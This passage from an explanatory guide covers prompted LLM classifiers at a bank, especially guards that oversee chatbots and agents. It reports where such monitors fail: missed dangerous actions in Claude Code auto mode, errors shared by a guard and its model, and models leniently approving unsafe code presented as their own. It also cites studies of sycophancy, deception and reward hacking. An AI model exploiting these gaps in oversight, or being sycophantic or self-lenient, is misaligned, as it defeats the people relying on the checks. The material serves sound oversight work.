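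That guarantee covers only the formula. The language model still determines which factors are present, and the factor the bank removed can influence that step. If the model is more likely to find an allegation in a rude message, rudeness will still affect the result even though the formula gives it no weight. The weights in IDEA also come from the model's general judgement of what makes an outcome likely, so the bank would have to compare them with its own rule. The bank could also write the formula itself, following TypeSafe's advice to ask narrow questions and combine the answers in code.

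*PRISM* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) deals with some of the uncertainty in the reading step. Its system predicts conflict events from news text. A language model extracts the factors several times, and the system treats the answers as imperfect measurements of the true values. It then makes the prediction using Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities in line with the evidence. If the model finds a factor in three of five readings, for example, the final probability can reflect that doubt.

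On a benchmark of armed conflicts, PRISM had an AUROC of 0.821 and an expected calibration error of 0.058. It can also return a set of possible outcomes that should include the right one 90% of the time. The sets included it 90.8% of the time and contained 1.38 outcomes on average, so the system often gave more than one answer. Jin and colleagues report how strongly each factor is associated with the prediction but set explicit limits on interpreting these associations, since a factor that predicts conflict doesn't necessarily cause it.

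*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) describes a separate method with the same name. The method estimates how much each factor raises or lowers a language model's probability, then builds a new probability from these contributions. It predicted better than direct prompting on standard datasets about income, heart disease, strokes and loan defaults.

Better accuracy may not be the main benefit. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to assess the evidence fact by fact in European Court of Human Rights cases, and its title suggests that combining such assessments calibrates trust rather than sharpening prediction. A formula would be worth considering for the bank even if accuracy didn't improve, because a reviewer can see which answer produced a wrong label. But IDEA's 50 samples for each incomplete case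 could mean up to 250,000 extra requests a day for the bank's 5,000 messages. A few fixed questions and a handwritten formula would cost much less.

The bank would still have to run invariance tests on each question. If adding "thanks" to a message changes the answer to "Does the customer allege a mistake?", the formula will give the wrong probability, however carefully the bank chose the weights.

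## Using prompted classifiers to check other AI systems

A classifier can oversee another AI system, and developers call a classifier used this way a guard. Suppose the bank adds a chatbot that answers customers and can block cards and refund fees. A guard could screen customers' messages before they reach the chatbot, the chatbot's replies before customers read them, and each refund before the money moves.

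A prompted classifier suits a bank with a new chatbot. The bank has no record of the chatbot's failures, so it has few examples to label, and it will want to change the rules as staff discover new problems. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends written policies for harms that are new or changing, for distinctions too subtle for a small classifier, and for work where label quality matters more than speed. An organisation can also start from a policy someone else has written. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides policy prompts for six kinds of risk, including dangerous challenges and violent roleplay, and urges developers to adapt them.

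Errors usually do more harm here than in sorting mail. Staff can redirect a misrouted complaint, but they may not be able to recover a deleted database or a leaked file. The bank also installs a guard because nobody has time to read every reply, so a problem the guard misses may go unnoticed.

### A model trained to apply any policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model in two sizes (120b and 20b), on 29 October 2025. The caller sends a policy and the content to check, which can be a single message or a whole chat. The model writes out its reasoning and gives a label. A bank could use it to check whether its chatbot promised a refund without approval, then send the same model a separate policy on investment advice.

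OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning its gpt-oss models to apply whatever policy they receive. The approach came from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for an internal test and two public datasets. In the internal test, the model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if its labels were right under every policy.

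| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column understate how accurate the models are on each individual policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used. The special training raised the larger model's score by 14 points on the internal test but by less than 3 on either public dataset, so its benefit for a single, simple policy may be small.

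OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than the model, and suggests considering such a classifier for more complex risks. It also says the model can be too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform carries. The model's written reasoning may misdescribe the policy, OpenAI adds, so a reviewer should keep the policy at hand.

### Independent tests and newer guards

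*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply long policies. It paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first had about 16 rules that a model could apply separately. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules, and the third expressed a similar structure in invented terms. The model had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke. It either worked from the whole policy or judged one rule at a time, with any related rules supplied.

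| Type of policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| Invented terms | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 12.1% |

The guard could often handle an exception once someone had put it next to the rule it modified, but it almost never got the whole list right when it had to find the exceptions itself. A bank using this guard should therefore split a long policy into separate questions, each with its own exceptions. Splitting the policy could require 29 requests per conversation instead of one, and it can also lower accuracy, as it did for GPT-5.5 on the separate rules.

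Many errors came from matching keywords without checking who said them or whether they were negated. A guard with this fault might flag a chatbot for promising a refund when it had written "I can't promise you a refund."

Language models wrote the conversations and policies in this benchmark, and a majority vote of models determined the correct labels. Experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed. Since one wrong label is enough to prevent an exact match, some of the models' apparent failures may be labeling errors.

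*SafePro* (2026) tested guard models on unsafe requests from professional work. Gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% of them on average, from 30% for government work to 83% for the information sector. Qwen3Guard, trained on fixed categories of harm, detected 10.9%. Two general models prompted with definitions of the safety categories detected 88% and 91%. A model sold as a guard won't necessarily do better than a general one.

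Newer guards aim for speed or small size. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes guards with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter version was 89.3% accurate on one benchmark of user-defined policies and 71.8% on another. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first picks the relevant policy from a tree of policies and then applies it, which may help it find the right rule. Its safety accuracy was 93.7% on 7,033 cases, and the two steps together took an average of 240 milliseconds. It picked the right policy 93.1% of the time, so choosing the wrong policy is still a fairly common source of error.

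### Cheap filters in front of slower models

Safety Reasoner is slow and uses a lot of computing, so OpenAI puts small, fast classifiers in front of it. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, these classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. They need high recall, because Safety Reasoner can't catch unsafe content that they don't pass on. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds something unsafe. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches.

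*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes two trained classifiers used in sequence. The first uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of the traffic. If the first uses 1 unit of compute per message and the second uses 3, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for running the second on everything. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that average, so the best way to save more is to reduce the compute it uses.

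A probe, which is a very small classifier that works on the internal activations of a model that is already running, can do this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which a probe screened everything and a language model checked what it passed on. The pair kept most of the language model's performance and cost little more to run than the probe alone. The bank could use a probe only with a chatbot whose activations it can access.

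The earlier cascades send a case to a second, more expensive model when the first is unsure, which wastes money if the second model is no better on that case. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) instead trains a small model to predict how much the expensive model would improve each answer. This worked better than relying on the first model's uncertainty over much of the range of budgets tested.

Anthropic uses a prompted classifier to check actions by Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, low-risk actions such as reading files skip the classifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the rest using a fixed prompt, in which an organisation can list its trusted systems, forbidden actions and exceptions. The first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons about the same material before deciding.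 Neither pass receives the agent's explanations, so the classifier has to judge the actions themselves.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed (52 cases) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass can only remove flags, so it reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the first pass alone would block 93 dangerous ones and about 8,500 harmless ones, which few developers would tolerate. With both passes, the system would block 83 dangerous ones and 400 harmless ones.

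The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The guard on the bank's chatbot could make the same mistake by treating a customer's "please sort out my fees" as permission to close an account.

In Anthropic's tests, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than a classifier did. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the classifier let through, so using both would have stopped just under 90%.

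A person who approves routine requests all day is a weak second check. In Anthropic's test, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and the testers had less at stake than they would in their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

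### Jev as a detector of alignment failures

A guard can also look for alignment failures, where a model behaves in ways its developers or users don't want. One example is sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on ten types of failure, including deception, privacy violations and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing it). They ran five small open models on 44 existing benchmarks, which gave 7,193 labelled cases.

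For most benchmarks, Jev answered one generic question, such as whether a response showed a named behaviour. Its median AUROC was 0.886, so it usually ranked a failure above a non-failure. Questions tailored to each benchmark raised AUROC by only 0.006 on new items, which could be due to chance. On the 19 benchmarks that normally use a paid language model for scoring, Jev cost $0.30 in total, while the usual scorers cost $18.96.

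The probabilities were much less reliable than the ranking. The expected calibration error was 0.047 when Guo and colleagues pooled all the benchmarks, but the median was 0.168 when they calculated it separately for each benchmark. Pooling can hide errors that cancel out. In the invented example below, the bank checks its chatbot for two failures and looks only at replies that the guard scored at 0.3.

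| Failure | Replies scored at 0.3 | Actual failures | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals another customer's data | 100 | 13 | 13% | 17 points too high |
| Agrees with a customer's mistake | 100 | 47 | 47% | 17 points too low |
| Both together | 200 | 60 | 30% | None |

The pooled calibration looks perfect because the guard overestimates data leaks as much as it underestimates sycophancy. A bank that trusted the pooled figure would expect 30 failures in each group but find 13 data leaks and 47 cases of sycophancy. A single threshold would then produce too many false alarms for data leaks, too many missed cases of sycophancy, or both.

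Some of the 0.168 calibration error is noise, because small benchmarks produce some error even when the probabilities are right. Perfect calibration would have given a median error of 0.074. But on 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the error was larger than chance would plausibly produce. Jev's average probability typically differed from the true failure rate by 12.5 percentage points.

Correcting for the base rate without labels, as one might after the mix of mail changes, made Jev's decisions worse. Choosing a threshold for each benchmark from ten labelled cases raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. But it slightly lowered F1 on benchmarks with well-checked labels, so a bank would need more than ten labels to be confident that a new threshold helped.

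Jev also needs to be told what counts as a failure. On a privacy benchmark, giving it the list of secrets raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95. The benchmark counted only leaks from that list, so the list revealed part of the answer. However, a bank may well have such a list and could give it to its guard.

Some of Jev's confident disagreements with a benchmark came from faults in the benchmark. For example, one test meant to measure sycophancy labelled answers by whether they were correct. Adding the true answer to Jev's input raised its AUROC on the official label from 0.54 to 0.94, but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.29 on a label for whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion.

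Language models had labelled many of the other benchmarks. Jev's median AUROC was 0.949 on benchmarks with unvalidated labels, most of which came from language models, and 0.872 on benchmarks with validated labels. The tasks differed between the two groups, which may explain the gap, but Jev could also have scored higher on the unvalidated labels by making the same mistakes as the models that produced them.

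### When the guard shares the chatbot's flaws

The bank could buy its chatbot and guard from different companies and still get two versions of the same model. If the chatbot runs on Qwen3.5-9B and the guard is the first version of Microsoft-Decision-1, they share a backbone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with the same base architecture make more of the same errors. If both models learned the wrong rule about refunds, for example, the guard will pass the chatbot's wrong answer.

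A model may also be too lenient with its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of code and other actions. The models gave better ratings when the action appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one test, presenting unsafe code as the model's earlier turn made the model five times more likely to approve it. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

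The bank can avoid much of this bias by sending the chatbot's action to the guard in a separate request. If the bank lets a model check its own actions in the same conversation, it should test the check on actions the model has just produced. Khullar and colleagues found much less bias when the examples came from people or other models, so testing on a fixed set of examples would make the check look better than it is.

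Using models from different families seems like an obvious remedy, but its benefit may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same claims. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

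Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 20%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 2% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, that rate rises to 6.3%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the rate to 5.1%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving the second model's error rate lowers it to 4.2%. A more accurate guard from the same model family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from a different family.

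Gorbett and colleagues found this pattern with 15 open models. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher across families. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so the bank should measure it for the pair it plans to use.

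Developers can find some errors shared by a classifier and the model it checks, without any labels, by giving both models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. Suppose they both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test finds those 6 errors but misses the other 4, because the models' answers are consistent and look correct.

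The bank can also add a trained detector, since its errors may come from different training data. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared a separate trained guard with an agent that had only the policy in its own prompt. The guard reduced the success rate of requests designed to cause violations by 40% to 44% and rejected fewer harmless requests. Shang and colleagues ran the agent's actions and used the recorded outcomes to help label them, so the labels didn't depend only on another model's output. The comparison supports having a separate guard, but it doesn't show that a trained guard is better than a separate prompted one.

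Agreement between a trained and a prompted classifier can be misleading too. *MUSE* (2026) compared WildGuard, a trained safety classifier built on a Mistral model, with a GPT-5.2 judge. They agreed on 98.3% of single exchanges but only 62.1% of longer conversations. When partly harmful answers also counted as unsafe, agreement on the longer conversations rose to 77.9%. WildGuard agreed with people on 72.9% of a smaller set.

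Human labels are the best check on errors that both models share. Guo and colleagues used 1,360 responses that people had labelled for harmful compliance. Jev and the benchmark's usual scorer, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with people about equally well, with a Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.809 and 0.811. But on responses from GPT-3.5, Jev's κ was 0.668 and the scorer's was 0.790, so the pooled scores hid a difference here as well. The bank should therefore have people label replies from its own chatbot, and repeat the test if it changes the chatbot's model.

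Most of those labels should come from a random sample of the replies the guard accepted, for the same reason that the bank samples its confidently sorted mail. With an open model, a probe can help find suspicious replies. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that two models both accepted, and 31% to 48% of its top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The detector did much worse on datasets it hadn't been trained on, so the bank would still need the random sample to estimate how many failures get through.

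## Keeping the classifier stable in use

A pre-release test score applies only to the prompt, model version and period of mail tested. Any of these can change while the classifier is in use, sometimes without any action by the bank. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a new model version or an edited prompt can alter how regulated software behaves with no visible change to its code.

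### What can change

| Source of change | Prompt with a hosted model | Prompt with an open model on the bank's machines | Trained classifier on the bank's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | Yes | Yes | No, but retraining has a similar effect |
| New model version | Yes, often when the vendor chooses | Only if the bank installs one | Only if the bank retrains |
| Retired model | Yes | No | No |
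| Different answers to the same message | Yes, more with some models than others | Usually few | Almost none |
| Changed messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A trained classifier on the bank's own machines avoids most of these problems, and so does an open general model, since nobody else can update or withdraw weights the bank has already downloaded. Neither protects the bank when its mail or its categories change. Customers may start writing about a new app, which researchers call data drift, or a regulator may widen the definition of a complaint, which they call concept drift. The bank's own software can also change the input, for example by adding a long legal footer to every email.

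### Sending the same message twice

Jev's answers vary only a little when the same request is repeated. At most 1.33% of its decisions changed in Sun and colleagues' test, and 4 of 510 labels (0.78%) changed in another study that Tang and Zheng cite. At 0.78%, about 39 of the bank's 5,000 daily messages would get a different label on a second try.

Other models can vary much more. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked three models the same questions about moral dilemmas again after days or weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%. Luna's answers matched no better after about three days than after two weeks, so most of the difference was probably run-to-run variation rather than a gradual change in the model. Its average position on the dilemmas hardly moved, even though 755 of 5,251 answers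 changed.

Many of these dilemmas were close calls, and the models ran at a setting that makes their output partly random. A complaints classifier's answers would probably vary less.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four models one question about each of 93 contracts. They asked it twelve times, using four versions of the request that left the contract and the question unchanged. Jev gave the same answer all twelve times for 84 contracts, but 17 of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was consistent for 76 contracts and wrong on 6 of them. A majority vote of three answers changed each model's accuracy by about a percentage point at most, which could be due to chance.

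### Updates by the vendor

A vendor may offer a model under both a dated name, which should always refer to the same version, and a general name, which the vendor can switch to newer versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same general name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

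Using a dated model name, the obvious precaution, may not always prevent changes to the model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a GPT-4o version dated August 2024. An effect that was strong in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight repeat runs in June. The researchers checked that their procedure and the model name had not changed, and concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model. This is a single case, and they could not see what had changed on OpenAI's side.

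*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, which might have been ordinary variation. The same small study found clearer differences between versions. Some Claude models returned empty results where an older one had filled them in, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data. A bank whose software looks for the word "complaint" in a fixed place could lose labels after a change like these, even if the new model classifies complaints more accurately.

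A product can also keep its name while the model behind it changes completely, as Microsoft-Decision-1 did when it moved from Qwen to Gemma 4. Smith reports that Microsoft also planned versions built on its own MAI models and on OpenAI's. Nearly all the studies of Jev in Tang and Zheng's review used the same version within a single week, so they couldn't show how much its decisions change between versions.

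A new model version is usually more accurate on average, but it can still get wrong what the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls these cases negative flips. The paper compares old and new versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters across six updates, all of which raised average accuracy, by between 4 and 29 points. But when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the new ones failed on 17 to 40 of these.

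The new model's confidence is of limited help in finding negative flips. On multiple-choice questions that the old version had answered correctly, low confidence in the new version predicted them well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85. Across all questions, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.63. The lower figures apply in live use, because the bank doesn't know which old answers were right. Other signals worked better for some tasks and updates, but none worked for all of them. The bank therefore needs labelled messages to find out what an update has broken.

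### Retired models

Sometimes the bank can't keep the old version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model, and warns that requests to the model will fail after the retirement date. Cloud platforms that sell access to the same model may set other dates. Retirements also affect customers who may never have dealt with Anthropic. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, the automation platform Make told its users that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would stop working after that day, and suggested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the replacement for Sonnet 4.

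Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it retires models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them available. It has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but that alone doesn't let customers keep using them.

Sixty days is enough time for a bank with a labelled test set to switch models. It can test several candidates in an afternoon and spend the remaining time adjusting the prompt and setting new thresholds. A bank that released its prompt without a test set would have to build one before the deadline or switch models without knowing what had changed.

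### A procedure for changes

The bank can handle prompt edits, new versions and replacement models in the same way.

1. Record the exact prompt, model version and settings with every decision, along with the probabilities the model returned. The settings include the thresholds and the order of the options.
2. Treat every prompt edit as a new release. Someone other than the writer approves it, and the bank keeps the old prompt so that it can go back.
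3. Run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of labelled messages. Run the old version twice, to find out how many decisions change by chance.
4. Compare the decisions message by message, and read the ones that changed.

Even a small edit can justify the second step. When Zhang and colleagues only moved a question from first to last place in the list of answers they asked for, 12 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 90 answers changed from right to wrong and 2 changed from wrong to right. In a similar test, none of Jev's 90 answers changed.

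To compare two versions, *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of a fixed set of requests whose outcome differs between them. A high value isn't necessarily bad, because the changes may be improvements, but the bank can use it to work out how many messages someone should read. *RADE* also recommends testing on fresh messages, since a fixed set gradually stops resembling the current mail.

Suppose the bank tests a new version on 1,000 labelled messages. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 880.

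| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 80 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, and 60 decisions differ. If the bank treated the two scores as results from separate samples, it would find that a gap of this size arises by chance about 15% of the time, and might ignore it. But both versions labelled the same messages, so the 940 on which they agree reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 60. If b messages became wrong and c became right,

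χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.7

If the two versions were equally accurate, this value would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 6.7 only about 1% of the time. The new version is therefore probably worse, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points.

Three times as many decisions changed as the two-point drop suggests, and the changes may be concentrated in one group of customers. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 messages are complaints because the bank deliberately included many of them. If all 40 new errors are missed complaints and all 20 corrections are former false alarms, recall has fallen by 20 percentage points. McNemar's test can't detect this because it counts every error the same.

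The changes can also cancel out, much as they did between Palla and colleagues' equally accurate prompts. With 30 messages newly wrong and 30 newly right, χ² would be zero. Zhang and colleagues found something close to this when Qwen3.5-4B answered 17 questions about each of 30 contracts, first all together and then in separate requests. The number of correct answers changed by only 4, but 87 of the 510 labels differed. Of these, 38 were newly wrong, 34 were newly right and 15 went from one wrong label to another.

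Some of the 60 changes may come from run-to-run variation rather than the update. At Jev's measured rates, the bank would expect 8 to 13 differences between two runs of the same version, so most of the 60 would come from the update. With a model that varied as much as GPT-5.6 Luna did on moral dilemmas, the bank would expect about 140 differences and could learn little from a single run of each version.

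### Monitoring live decisions

A bank with a trained classifier can compare each week's mail with the training data. With a prompted classifier, it has to compare new mail with mail from a chosen reference period, such as the first month after release.

The share of messages that the classifier flags is the easiest figure to track. On the bank's original test set it was 6%, or about 300 messages a day, and chance alone would seldom move the daily count by more than about 35. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) lists two standard measures for automatic monitoring. The Population Stability Index compares the shares of each label in two periods:

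PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If flags rise from 6% to 9% of the mail, the index is only 0.013. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable, so the bank would get no warning even though the complaints team had 150 more messages a day. For a rare class, the bank should watch the count directly.

The other measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares the distributions of confidence scores from two periods. It finds the score for which the share of messages below it differs most. For example, 90% of the test messages had a probability below 0.1. If that share fell to 86% on a later day, the 4-point gap would exceed the 2.7 points that chance would usually produce with 5,000 messages on each day. The test can detect a drop in the classifier's certainty before its labels change much.

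The bank can't tell from these figures whether the classifier or the mail has changed. To find out, it can send the same 500 old messages to the model every day, which costs about 4 cents a day at Jev's price. About four labels will differ from the day before if Jev hasn't changed, and about 30 if an update changes 6% of decisions.

Only people can tell whether the labels are right. Suppose staff label 200 random messages a week without seeing the classifier's answers. At the usual error rate of 3%, they will find about six mistakes a week. If the bank investigates whenever they find eleven or more in a week, it will have a false alarm about once every 25 weeks. If the error rate doubles, the bank has a 65% chance of noticing in the first week and an 88% chance of noticing within two weeks.

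Appeals and repeat complaints cost nothing to collect but arrive late, and customers who give up never send them. The table gives rough estimates of how soon each check would reveal a fault.

| Fault | Daily rerun of old messages | Flag rate and confidence | 200 labels a week | Appeals and repeat complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, and accuracy falls by 2 points | By the next day | Within days if most changes go one way, otherwise perhaps never | A few weeks | Weeks |
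| A prompt edit makes the model flag far too much | By the next day | Within hours | First week | Seldom, since staff notice sooner |
| Customers make a new kind of complaint that the model misses | Never | Perhaps never | Weeks or months if it is rare | Weeks |
| The bank's definition of a complaint becomes outdated | Never | Never | Only if the labellers use the new definition | Weeks or months |

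The new kind of complaint is the hardest fault to catch. If it makes up 0.2% of the mail, one will appear in the weekly sample about every two and a half weeks. The daily check of low-scoring messages would find one somewhat sooner. A trained classifier has the same weakness and would need the same checks.

### Many organisations, one model

If several banks use the same model, an update can change all their classifiers on the same day, and a customer whose messages it misreads may have the same trouble at each bank. Buying from different vendors doesn't necessarily prevent this, because their models may share a base model. For example, the first version of Microsoft-Decision-1 and another decision model, Nimble-9B, both came from Qwen3.5-9B.

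Products built on the same backbone can behave differently. Iqbal and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B with Nimble-9B, which differs from it only by a small set of added weights. Nimble was better calibrated on requests to assistants but scored 12 macro-F1 points lower on financial sentiment. Products that share a backbone may therefore share some errors but not others.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a harder set, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no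 published connection between them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods and designs as causes. These correlations probably overstate how much classifiers' errors would overlap, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, even if they have nothing else in common.

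Copies of one model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model. The number of independent judgements that n such copies are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies are therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. Ten banks with different policy prompts would presumably differ more than ten copies given the same task, but nobody should count their decisions as ten separate opinions.

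*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excess agreement can change drastically depending on which models and questions are chosen and how independence is defined. For example, if one wrong answer is much more tempting than the others, people would also choose it more often than chance predicts.

### Rejection by several institutions

Shared errors matter most when someone needs approval from only one institution. Suppose five banks screen loan applications, and each wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If their errors were independent, all five would reject one suitable applicant in 100,000. If they used the same classifier in the same way, all five would reject the same one in ten, and applying to another of the five would not help those applicants.

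*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes a simulated hiring experiment. Twenty language models rated 60 résumés against job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% received none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, 75% would receive none, because every firm would interview the same people.

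Some of those applicants were unsuitable, so the 20% includes some fair rejections. But it shows that using a variety of models protects applicants much less than the number of firms suggests. Choosing models from one company, or only the latest models, made exclusion somewhat more common, but the increase was small compared with the increase from having every firm use one model.

The same experiment also showed some benefits of sharing a model. In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill and kept making offers until someone accepted. About the same number of people found work whichever models the firms used. When all the firms used the same model, the people hired got jobs they liked better on average, because they had more offers to choose from. People who could send many applications also had less of an advantage. Someone with 30 applications was about seven times as likely to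 find a job as someone with one if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model.

These benefits are averages, and people whom the shared model underrates may not receive them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises theoretical work with a similar result, in which a shared model can help applicants find a match but makes outcomes more variable for those at high risk. The simulation also assumes that firms work down the list until they fill their jobs. A lender can make fewer loans, so the benefit to applicants may not carry over to credit.

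### Fixing a shared flaw once

A flaw in a shared model is also easier to deal with in some ways. If a hundred banks train their own classifiers, each may have a different fault that its own team has to find, whereas one team can find a fault in a shared model for all of them. For example, Sun and colleagues found that Jev often follows the names "yes" and "no" instead of the definitions attached to them, and any organisation that uses Jev can now check its own questions for the problem. If the vendor corrects the model, someone whom five banks misjudged for the same reason may benefit at all five.

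This works best for faults that outsiders can reproduce with public examples. A fault that affects a few customers at each bank may look like bad luck to each of them, and they would see the pattern only by sharing their records. The vendor also has to accept that the fault exists and correct it without causing too many new ones. The correction is another update, so every bank would have to rerun its test messages and read the decisions that changed.

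## Who answers for the decisions

Banks that share a faulty model still have to answer to their own customers. Someone at each bank has to decide whether the classifier is good enough to use and explain its decisions when a customer objects. Training a classifier divided this work among policy staff, annotators and engineers, so several people saw the classification rule before release, whereas one person can do all of the work with a prompt.

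### Roles and sign-off

Palla and colleagues expect the jobs of policy writer and engineer to converge. Policy writers will have to learn how models respond to prompts, and engineers who edit prompts will shape policy, often with no training in it. For example, an engineer who shortens the bank's prompt to save tokens might delete the sentence about polite complaints without realising that this changes the rule. In the short term, Palla and colleagues recommend joint working sessions and shared documentation. They think organisations may later employ "AI policy translators" who understand both policy and engineering.

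They also warn that organisations may start choosing rules because a model can apply them easily. The bank might decide to count only explicit allegations as complaints, since the model labels those reliably. That could be a sensible decision, but the head of complaints should be the one to make it.

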